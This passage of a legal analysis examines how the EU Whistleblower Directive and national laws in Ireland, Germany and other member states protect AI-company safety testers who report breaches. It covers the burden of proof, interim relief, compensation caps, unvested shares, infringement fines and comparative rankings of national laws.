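Suppose the company searches the tester's files after the report and finds that they once copied test data to a private laptop, which broke company rules. The company says this justified the dismissal, but it would not have searched the files without the report.

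The company might win under the words "duly justified grounds" in Article 21(5). Recital 93 is stricter and requires the company to show that its action "was not linked in any way" to the report. Nowers and Terracol think the article's wording is ambiguous enough to leave workers with much of the burden of proof. Government Accountability Project criticises national laws that let employers rely on what they found in investigations prompted by the report.

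The recital's reading fits the Directive better, because an employer that searches long enough can find a fault in almost anyone. Under that reading, the company should still win against the tester if routine monitoring had caught the copying and the company dismisses everyone who does the same.

Irish dismissal law instead requires that the dismissal resulted "wholly or mainly" from the report. A tester whose report was a real but minor reason for their dismissal could therefore lose their case, even though the Directive seems to protect them.

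A Czech case shows how a court can avoid the question of remedies. Jan Benýšek, who headed the insolvency division at the Justice Ministry, reported his superior for allegedly interfering in insolvency exams. The government then abolished his post in a reorganisation. According to Transparency International's *EU Whistleblower Protection*, the courts held that protection against retaliation didn't apply to structural changes. He later won a competition for his old job, which Transparency International attributes more to public pressure than to the law.

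That approach would be dangerous at AI companies, which often reorganise their research teams. A company could abolish the safety team a week after one of its members reported a breach. Reorganisations can be genuine, but the Directive lists lay-offs as a form of retaliation, so the employer should have to prove that it didn't lay the person off because of the report.

### Keeping the job while the case runs

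Article 21(6) requires member states to offer interim relief, temporary protection until the court decides. Recital 96 explains that a dismissal can ruin a worker financially and become hard to reverse.

Irish law lets dismissed whistleblowers like the Dublin tester apply to the Circuit Court for interim relief, normally within 21 days. If there are likely to be substantial grounds for the claim, the court can order the company to take the tester back or, if the company refuses, to keep paying them until the case ends.

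The Munich tester has to rely on general labour law. German courts don't usually order an employer to take back a dismissed worker until the worker wins at first instance, unless the dismissal is plainly invalid or the works council has objected to it.

Some countries protect whistleblowers before their retaliation case is decided. In Bulgaria, the authority that receives external reports can certify that someone is a protected whistleblower, which suspends the alleged retaliation until an inspection or court case is over. Latvian law gives whistleblowers temporary protection in court as a right, rather than at the judge's discretion. Some NEIWA members want every country to recognise whistleblower status as soon as someone reports, because a remedy that comes only after retaliation leaves the worker exposed in the meantime.

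### What full compensation includes

Article 21(8) requires "full compensation" for the damage, "in accordance with national law". The recitals mention past wages, future income, the cost of changing occupation, legal and medical expenses, and pain and suffering. They also mention reinstatement, but Nowers and Terracol point out that the Directive doesn't require it.

Lawmakers foresaw that large organisations might routinely pay compensation to avoid reinstating people they had dismissed. The risk is especially high with AI developers, because a year of a researcher's salary is a trivial expense for them. Compensation based on financial loss may deter them even less, because a sought-after researcher can find a new job within weeks and have little loss to claim.

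Irish law limits compensation for an ordinary unfair dismissal to 104 weeks' pay. The act published by the Law Reform Commission raises the limit to 260 weeks' pay if the dismissal was for a protected disclosure. The 260-week limit also applies to retaliation short of dismissal, except for some unpaid workers, who can get up to €15,000.

In 2023 an Irish adjudication officer awarded €91,000, or five years' pay, to a massage therapist from outside the EU. She had reported her employers after she refused to provide sexual services and they let her go. Transparency International writes that the award recognised her emotional and professional harm and far exceeded standard compensation for financial loss.

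An Irish award can also be up to 25% lower if the worker's sole or main motive was not to get the wrongdoing investigated. This is hard to reconcile with the Directive, which makes motive irrelevant and requires full compensation.

The cap may also conflict with EU law. In *Marshall* (1993), the Court of Justice rejected a British limit of £6,250 on compensation for a dismissal that was sex discrimination, because the limit could prevent adequate compensation. The government could answer that the Whistleblower Directive leaves compensation to national law. Government Accountability Project itself reads the Directive as not requiring countries to change their existing rules on remedies. *Marshall* seems the better guide, since a capped payment isn't full compensation if the loss exceeds the cap. But Marshall could rely on a directive against her employer because it was a public health authority.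 The Dublin tester has a private employer and may have to seek any loss above the cap from the state.

### Unvested shares

AI companies often pay workers partly in shares that "vest", or become the worker's property in stages, as long as the worker stays. Someone who leaves early usually loses the shares that haven't vested. Article 19 covers retaliation that causes this loss, because it includes "financial loss".

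The leading Irish decision on such shares is an unfair dismissal case that didn't involve whistleblowing. Gary Rooney, a manager at Twitter's Irish subsidiary, didn't tick a box in Elon Musk's November 2022 email asking staff to commit to long hours. Twitter treated this as a resignation. In 2024 the Workplace Relations Commission, which hears employment claims first, awarded him €550,131 and counted his shares as pay. In April 2026 the Labour Court agreed that the dismissal was unfair but cut the award to €201,458, according to RTÉ's *Labour Court cut award to former X executive by 63%*.

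A&L Goodbody's *Employee equity plans under the spotlight* explains the difference. Rooney received eleven grants of shares, and each time he signed terms saying that if his job ended, even unlawfully, he would lose his unvested shares and could claim nothing for them. Irish law voids any agreement that excludes or limits the Unfair Dismissals Acts. The court held that these terms did neither because they did not stop him from bringing a claim, as The Irish Times' *Twitter’s payout to unfairly dismissed manager is slashed* (2026) also reports.

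In *O'Connell v Lionbridge*, the Workplace Relations Commission excluded shares because a foreign parent company had granted them. In Rooney's case, the Labour Court didn't accept that this alone was decisive. A&L Goodbody reports that academics have questioned the Rooney decision and that the law is not fully settled.

A whistleblower has a better argument than Rooney because Article 24 prohibits any agreement that limits the Directive's remedies, which include full compensation. A clause that excludes most of a worker's loss from the calculation limits compensation in practice, even if the company argues that its share terms only define what counts as pay.

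### A dismissal in figures

Suppose the Dublin tester earns €150,000 a year and has unvested shares worth €1.2 million, which would vest evenly over three years. The company dismisses the tester for making the report. After a year without work, the tester finds a job that pays €100,000 and offers no shares.

Over three years, the tester loses €250,000 in salary: €150,000 in the first year and €50,000 in each of the next two. The lost shares bring the financial loss to €1.45 million. Adding €30,000 in legal costs and €20,000 for distress brings the total to €1.5 million. The example ignores tax and assumes that the share price stays the same and that the tester would otherwise have kept the job.

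| Rule | Maximum | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | None | €1,500,000 |
| Irish cap, shares count as loss and as pay | €2,750,000 | €1,450,000 |
| Irish cap, shares count as loss but not as pay | €750,000 | €750,000 |
| Irish cap, shares count as neither, as in Rooney's case | €750,000 | €250,000 |

The Irish rows leave out legal costs and distress because compensation for unfair dismissal is normally for financial loss. The maximum is five years' pay, so its amount depends on whether the shares count as pay.

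If the court follows the Rooney decision, the tester recovers €250,000, a sixth of the total loss. That is well below the cap, so the tester's lawyer should concentrate on getting the shares counted. Irish law also allows a civil claim for damages without such a cap, but a worker can't pursue both claims over the same matter.

The Munich tester may not need compensation for the shares. If a German court finds the dismissal invalid, the employment never ended, so the tester can argue that the shares kept vesting. Terms like Twitter's are meant to prevent this by cancelling the shares even if the termination later proves invalid.

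### Other losses in AI jobs

The Directive's wording covers most of the other ways an AI company could punish a worker, but some of the losses are hard to measure.

| Harm | Does Article 19 cover it? | How to measure the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from a share sale | Yes, as financial loss or unfair treatment | Sale price minus what the shares are still worth |
| Less computing power, or removal from a project | Yes, as a transfer of duties or disadvantageous treatment | Lost bonus or promotion, and harm to the worker's career |
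| Loss of a visa tied to the job | Not by name, but it can result from a banned dismissal | Moving costs and lower pay elsewhere |
| A freelancer's contract not renewed | Yes, as loss of business | Expected fees, reduced for the chance that the contract would have ended anyway |
| Informal blacklisting | Yes, but an agreement may be hard to prove | Difference between likely and actual earnings |

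Many AI companies are private, so staff can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. A worker left out of a sale still owns the shares, so if the price later rises, the company can argue that the worker lost nothing. The worker could answer that they needed the money at the time, for example to pay tax on the shares. Stock options, which give the right to buy shares at a fixed price, often expire soon after the worker leaves. If they expire unused, the worker loses the difference between the share price and the fixed price.

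A researcher who loses access to computing power may keep their full salary but be unable to do their job, so money is a poor remedy. For retaliation short of dismissal, an Irish adjudicator can order the employer to take "a specified course of action", which could include restoring access. The employer may have a good security reason for cutting off someone who has downloaded sensitive files, but it would have to prove it. It would also have to explain why it cut off all access if blocking one folder would have been enough.

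A worker on a visa may need a fast remedy more than compensation. Under EU rules that apply in Germany, skilled workers from outside the EU who hold a Blue Card can generally be unemployed for three months before they risk losing it, or six months if they have held it for at least two years. A labour court may take longer than that to decide, so interim relief that keeps the worker employed may be the only remedy that arrives in time. The ban on retaliation also covers threats, so a manager who threatens to end a worker's visa sponsorship over a report is already breaking it.

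The Directive mentions failure to renew a temporary employment contract, but for service contracts it mentions only early termination or cancellation. A red-teamer whose freelance contract is not renewed can still rely on "loss of business" and on the ban on any form of retaliation. Evidence that the company had renewed the contract several times, or had already planned the next project, would help show that the red-teamer lost work and how much it was worth.

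Blacklisting is the hardest form of retaliation to prove. Article 19 describes it as based on a formal or informal agreement across a sector or industry. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and many of their senior researchers know one another, so one phone call could end a worker's job application. One call may not amount to an industry-wide agreement, but it could still count as a negative reference or harm to the worker's reputation. The worker first has to find out about the call. EU data protection law lets them ask both companies for the personal data they hold, which might reveal an email or interview note, but probably not an unrecorded conversation.

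### Help with the case and penalties for the employer

Under Article 20, member states must provide free, independent advice and effective help from authorities. They must also provide legal aid in criminal cases and cross-border civil cases under existing EU rules, while legal aid in other proceedings depends on national law. Member states may choose whether to offer financial and psychological support.

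According to the recitals, a worker who could recover legal fees at the end of a case may be unable to pay them at the start. In a German labour court, each side normally pays its own lawyer at first instance, so the Munich tester may have to pay these fees even if they win. Slovakia's whistleblower office can pay for a private lawyer, and French courts can order payments for legal fees and living expenses.

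An authority should also give the worker proof that they made an external report, which helps at the first step of a claim.

Article 23 of the Directive requires penalties for people and companies that retaliate, hinder reports, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a reporting person's identity. A manager can therefore be personally liable. The size of the penalties varies widely between countries. Fines normally go to the state, so a whistleblower still has to claim compensation separately. Some members of the Network of European Integrity and Whistleblowing Authorities (NEIWA) want the fines to be used to compensate whistleblowers.

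### No reward for a successful report

The Directive doesn't entitle people to a reward for reporting, even if their information leads to a large fine. If the tester's report led the Commission to fine a developer the maximum 3% of its €10 billion annual turnover, the tester would get none of the €300 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, pays eligible informants 10% to 30% of the money collected when sanctions exceed $1 million.

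The EU's market abuse regulation lets member states pay rewards for information about offences such as insider trading, but the AI Act has no similar provision.

A reward could make up for shares that a court refuses to count, and it could persuade a well-paid researcher to take the risk. It could also tempt someone to wait while a breach grows, in the hope of a larger fine. In France, a worker who is paid could lose their protection, because the law requires whistleblowers to act without direct financial compensation.

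## How well do member states carry out the Directive?

All 27 member states have now passed a whistleblower law, but *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (EU Whistleblowing Monitor, 2026) found that none of these laws fully complies with the Directive. The Court of Justice has fined six governments for passing their laws late. By April 2026 the Commission had not taken enforcement action over defects in the laws, although these now matter more to workers than the delays.

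### Late laws

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the Directive. By then only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had adopted complete laws and notified the European Commission. Eight more states did so in 2022 and 13 in 2023, according to the Commission's report on the national laws, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024). Belgium, Estonia and Poland had still not done so by the end of 2023.

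In January 2022 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against the 24 late states. These proceedings start with a formal letter, continue with a "reasoned opinion" that sets a final deadline, and can end in the Court of Justice. In March 2023 the Commission took six of the states to the Court and asked it to fine them.

Poland was the first of the six states to lose at the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Case C-147/23* (2024). Taylor Wessing's *The Court of Justice of the European Union has issued a judgment* (2024) lists the amounts it had to pay. The other five states all lost on a single day in 2025, and the Court's press release *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) lists their fines.

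| State | Judgment | Lump sum | Daily payment if still late at judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 25 April 2024 | €7,000,000 | €40,000 |
| Germany | 6 March 2025 | €34,000,000 | None |
| Czechia | 6 March 2025 | €2,300,000 | None |
| Hungary | 6 March 2025 | €1,750,000 | None |
| Estonia | 6 March 2025 | €500,000 | €1,500 |
| Luxembourg | 6 March 2025 | €375,000 | None |

The lump sums add up to about €45.9 million. Nowers puts the total at just over €3.8 million, which must be a mistake, because Poland's fine alone was larger.

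Estonia may never have owed the daily fine, because its law took effect in September 2024, six months before the judgment. However, the EU Whistleblowing Monitor describes the fine as continuing.

### Germany's €34 million

In *Commission v Germany* (2025), Germany gave the Court of Justice of the European Union three reasons for its delay. It had no uniform whistleblower system to build on, the new reporting channels could be expensive for businesses, and the 2021 election and an objection from the Bundesrat, the upper house, had held up the bill. The Court rejected all three because a state can't use domestic difficulties to excuse a missed deadline.

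Germany's federal act took effect on 2 July 2023, but the Court found that Germany had not fully implemented the Directive until 18 July 2024. Germany's regions regulate reporting channels in local government, and some took another year to pass their laws. Germany argued that municipal staff could use the federal reporting office in the meantime. The Court rejected this argument because EU lawmakers considered internal reporting particularly important.

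The Commission based its proposed fine on a flat rate of €1,000 a day. It multiplied this by 10 for seriousness and by 6.16 for Germany's ability to pay, which came to €61,600 for each of the 561 days before the federal act. For the next 382 days it lowered the seriousness factor to 1, bringing the total to about €36.9 million. The Court criticised the Commission for applying the factor of 10 automatically and for including population in its measure of ability to pay, but still set the fine at €34 million.

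Luxembourg transposed the Directive 516 days late, according to Delano's *Luxembourg condemned for late transposition of whistleblowers directive*. Germany's federal act came only about six weeks later, but Germany's fine was about 90 times larger. Most of the difference is probably due to Germany's larger economy.

The fines go to the Commission, so a tester fired by a Munich company in 2022 for reporting a breach would have received none of the €34 million.

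### Errors in the national laws

The Commission published its report on the national laws in July 2024. It compared the text of the laws with the Directive, using outside research, but did not examine how the laws worked in practice because they were too new. It found that every state had transposed the main provisions, but many had made mistakes in the details. Some of these mistakes could affect AI workers.

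| Error | States | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against lawsuits is too narrow | Most | The company can sue a colleague who helped with the report |
| Rules on internal reporting are wrong, for example on diligent follow-up | Most | The company can neglect a report without breaking national law |
| Protection for obtaining documents is too narrow | About half | A tester is liable for copying an evaluation report |
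| Duty to pass on misdirected reports is incomplete | About half | A national office keeps a report that only the AI Office can act on |
| The law omits EU acts that lawmakers added to the Directive's annex | Several | The national list of covered breaches is out of date |
| No explicit protection for reports to EU institutions | Some | An employer disputes protection for a report to the AI Office |

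The report rarely names the states that made each mistake, so a worker can't use it to check their own country's law.

By 2024 lawmakers had added four acts to the Directive's annex, and several states had not included such additions in their own laws. These states could overlook the AI Act even more easily, because it is not in the annex.

### Why defective laws have gone unpunished

Whistleblower-Netzwerk complained to the Commission in September 2023 that the German act broke the Directive on 12 points, according to heise online's *Late whistleblower protection*. A Hungarian organisation has also complained to the Commission about Hungary's law.

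Fines are lacking partly because EU law makes late transposition easier to punish than defective transposition. If a state has not notified the Commission of a law that transposes a directive, the Court can fine it in the first judgment. If the state has notified a complete but defective law, the Commission normally has to win a judgment that the law is wrong first. It can bring a second case and ask for a fine only if the state then fails to comply.

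Defects are also harder to prove than lateness. In the German case, the Commission pointed out that the act had no specific penalty for vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers. Germany answered that its fines for retaliation already covered such lawsuits. The Court could fine Germany for being late without deciding who was right.

A government therefore risks less by passing a defective law on time than by passing a good one late. This is a bad incentive, because a worker who loses a case under a defective law is little better off than a worker with no law to rely on.

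The Commission has had some success with other kinds of pressure. Bulgaria, Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Romania have all amended their first laws. Nowers writes that several of these changes followed feedback from the Commission or were linked to conditions on EU recovery money. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor reports that the Slovak government dropped its attempt to abolish its whistleblowing authority after EU enforcement and a court suspension. But the Commission can't rely on recovery money forever, and a government that doesn't need it can ignore informal advice.

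### Scoring the laws

In April 2026 the Government Accountability Project and the Whistleblowing International Network published scores for all 27 member states. The two organisations compared the laws in force on 31 December 2025 with 20 standards based on the Directive, human rights case law and international guidance. A state received one point for substantially meeting a standard, half a point for partly meeting it, and nothing for failing it.

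The states scored an average of 14.2 out of 20. Germany scored lowest, with 10, and Cyprus and Romania scored highest, with 18 each. The table lists some of the strongest and weakest items, with the states' combined points as a share of the maximum.

| Item | Share of maximum |
|---|---|
| Protection for people other than employees | 94% |
| Ban on a wide range of retaliation | 91% |
| Ban on gagging clauses | 89% |
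| Full compensation | 50% |
| Burden of proof on the employer | 41% |
| Return to the worker's former job or status | 35% |
| Protection for reports made as part of the job | 15% |

National laws are thus fairly good at defining who is protected and what employers may not do, but worse at helping workers win a case and recover their losses. The lowest figure is for reports made to managers outside a formal channel, for which the researchers found no adequate protection in 21 states. This is particularly bad for safety testers, whose job is to tell managers about problems.

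The study is useful for comparing legal texts, but it doesn't measure how often whistleblowers win. Every standard counts equally, so good public information earns a state as many points as a right to interim relief. Small differences in states' scores mean little. For example, Slovakia and Sweden receive full marks for interim relief, but an annex lists them among the countries where it is missing or limited.

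The low figure for the burden of proof also needs careful interpretation. The researchers marked several countries down because an employer can win by showing justified reasons for its action. But Article 21(5) of the Directive itself refers to "duly justified grounds", so some of the states may have scored zero because they followed the Directive's wording closely.

### Evidence from practice

*How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026) looks at how courts and authorities apply the laws. The study, written for Transparency International, draws on 19 national experts, court cases and evidence about the authorities' work.

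The study found that penalties for violating whistleblower laws range from €15 to €1 million. Authorities rarely impose them, and when they do, the amounts tend to be low. Whistleblowers rarely get their jobs back, and compensation is often slow, capped or hard to obtain. Authorities also process few reports that they formally recognise as whistleblowing, which the study links to low awareness, narrow interpretation of the law and limited access to advice.

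National experts can notice problems that a comparison of legal texts would miss, such as a court interpreting a good law narrowly. But they can't tell how common a problem is if their government doesn't publish the figures. The small number of recognised reports could mean that people are afraid to report or that authorities are rejecting reports on technical grounds. Nowers and Terracol cite evidence that the number of reports has risen in some countries since the Directive came into force.

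Transparency International's *Whistleblowing Authorities in Europe* found that no country's institutions provide everything whistleblowers need, from advice and protection to enforcement and data collection. A worker may have to go to one office about the breach and another about retaliation, and both may be understaffed.

### Interviews with whistleblowers

VoiceGuard's *Needs Analysis* is about the experience of reporting. Researchers on the project, which the EU partly funds, interviewed 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals who support them, including lawyers, judges and psychologists, in Bulgaria, Czechia, Greece, Luxembourg, Romania and Spain.

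Many interviewees described internal channels as "compliance theatre", meaning the channels existed on paper but nothing came of the reports. Employers often tried to discredit the whistleblower before investigating the report. Retaliation was often subtler than dismissal, such as bullying or isolation, and began long before any court could help. Even whistleblowers who won their cases could lose money, because courts often awarded less in legal costs than lawyers charged.

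Researchers can learn from interviews why people stay silent or give up, which they can't learn from legal rankings or counts of court cases. But interviews don't show what happens to most whistleblowers, because people whose employers handled their reports quietly and fairly have less reason to seek help from a support organisation or talk to researchers.

Luxembourg was an exception, with 80% of respondents feeling that their report was handled professionally and 60% feeling protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other five countries. If the respondents were the whistleblowers who were interviewed, the Luxembourg figures could represent as few as five people, so they are weak evidence that the country as a whole does well.

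Still, the VoiceGuard results differ from the ranking. Luxembourg scored only 13 out of 20 in the ranking, while Romania, which shared first place, was among the five countries with poor VoiceGuard results. The VoiceGuard sample is too small to prove the ranking wrong, but the difference is a reason not to choose where to work by a country's score.

The three studies agree that remedies are the main weakness. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because some people worked on more than one study. Nowers contributed to the Transparency International study and reviewed the Irish assessment for the ranking, and several Transparency International chapters reviewed the assessments of other countries. However, the Commission also found that several national laws had inadequate rules on interim relief and compensation, and the EESC heard on its country visits that long procedures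 and fear of retaliation undermine confidence in reporting.

### The Commission's evaluation

The Commission is evaluating the Directive as a whole. It asked for initial comments in August 2025 and received 74. According to Nowers and Terracol, more than half came from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences, mostly in Ireland. A public questionnaire followed and closed on 22 April 2026.

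On 27 November 2026, experts from all the member states met the European Commission in Brussels. According to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije), the agenda included national statistics for 2024 and 2025 and preliminary findings from the study on which the Commission will base its evaluation. The Commission promised in 2024 to submit its final report by 2026 at the latest, so it has little time left.

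The best argument for amending the Directive is that some of its weaknesses are in the text, so infringement cases can't fix them. The Directive doesn't require states to cover breaches of purely national law, offer reinstatement or protect charities that advise whistleblowers, and the Commission can only make a state do what the Directive already requires.

Many campaigners nevertheless want to keep the Directive's text unchanged. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* warns that reopening it could undermine existing protection, and that the main problems are in national laws and practice. The EU is trying to reduce administrative burdens on companies, and Nowers and Terracol expect business groups to ask lawmakers to raise the threshold for internal reporting channels from 50 workers to 250.

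That change would affect AI companies, because even a large developer may have only a small subsidiary in each country. The Munich tester's employer, with 80 workers, would no longer need a reporting office, so the tester might have no protected way to raise a problem inside the company. Shared channels would be a better way to reduce small companies' costs.

Campaigners want the Commission to publish guidance and sue states whose laws are defective. Guidance could explain what an employer has to prove, for example, but courts would not have to follow it. A national court could get a binding answer by asking the Court of Justice what "duly justified grounds" means. This would avoid the risk of reopening the Directive to amendment, but a suitable case would have to reach a judge willing to ask.

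### AI workers in Ireland, France, the Netherlands and Germany

Mistral is based in Paris, and large American AI developers have offices in cities such as Dublin and Munich. The table shows how France, Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands did in the Government Accountability Project's 2026 ranking.

| Country | Score out of 20 | Standards that earned no points |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 16.5 | Burden of proof, legal costs |
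| France | 16 | Freedom to choose how to report, conditions for protection, burden of proof |
| Netherlands | 12 | Access to a court, burden of proof, compensation, interim relief, personal liability |
| Germany | 10 | Confidentiality, access to a court, conditions for protection, burden of proof, compensation, interim relief, legal costs, regular review |

All four countries scored zero for the burden of proof. Even if that score is too harsh, AI workers there should expect an employer who dismisses them for reporting to give another reason, and a judge to take it seriously. Dated appraisals and messages from before the report that praise their work would help them rebut that reason.

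The ranking probably understates the value of Irish, French and Dutch law to AI workers. States usually got no extra points for going beyond the Directive, so protecting people who report lawful dangers hardly counted. A Dutch tester who warns about a lawful but dangerous model is more likely to be protected than the scores suggest, but may still struggle to keep an income while the case runs.

Irish law offers a good chance of interim relief, but the complaints to the Commission suggest that reporting can go badly in Ireland too. Those complaints came from people who chose to write in, so they don't prove that Ireland is worse than other countries. Ireland scored zero for legal costs, so a tester in Dublin should find out how to pay for a lawyer before reporting.

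Germany's last place may understate how well established staff are protected, since they can often rely on ordinary dismissal law, as the clinic administrator did. A newly hired researcher depends much more on the whistleblower act, and the act's fines are unlikely to deter a large developer. According to heise online, lawmakers set the maximum fine for retaliation at €50,000, half of what they had first planned. Even if a company can face up to ten times that under Germany's general rules on fines, the amount is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

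All of these studies came out before Article 87 took effect, so none of them tested how national systems handle reports about the AI Act. The Commission's findings suggest that before writing to the AI Office, a worker outside Germany and Ireland should check whether the national law covers the AI Act and protects reports to EU institutions.
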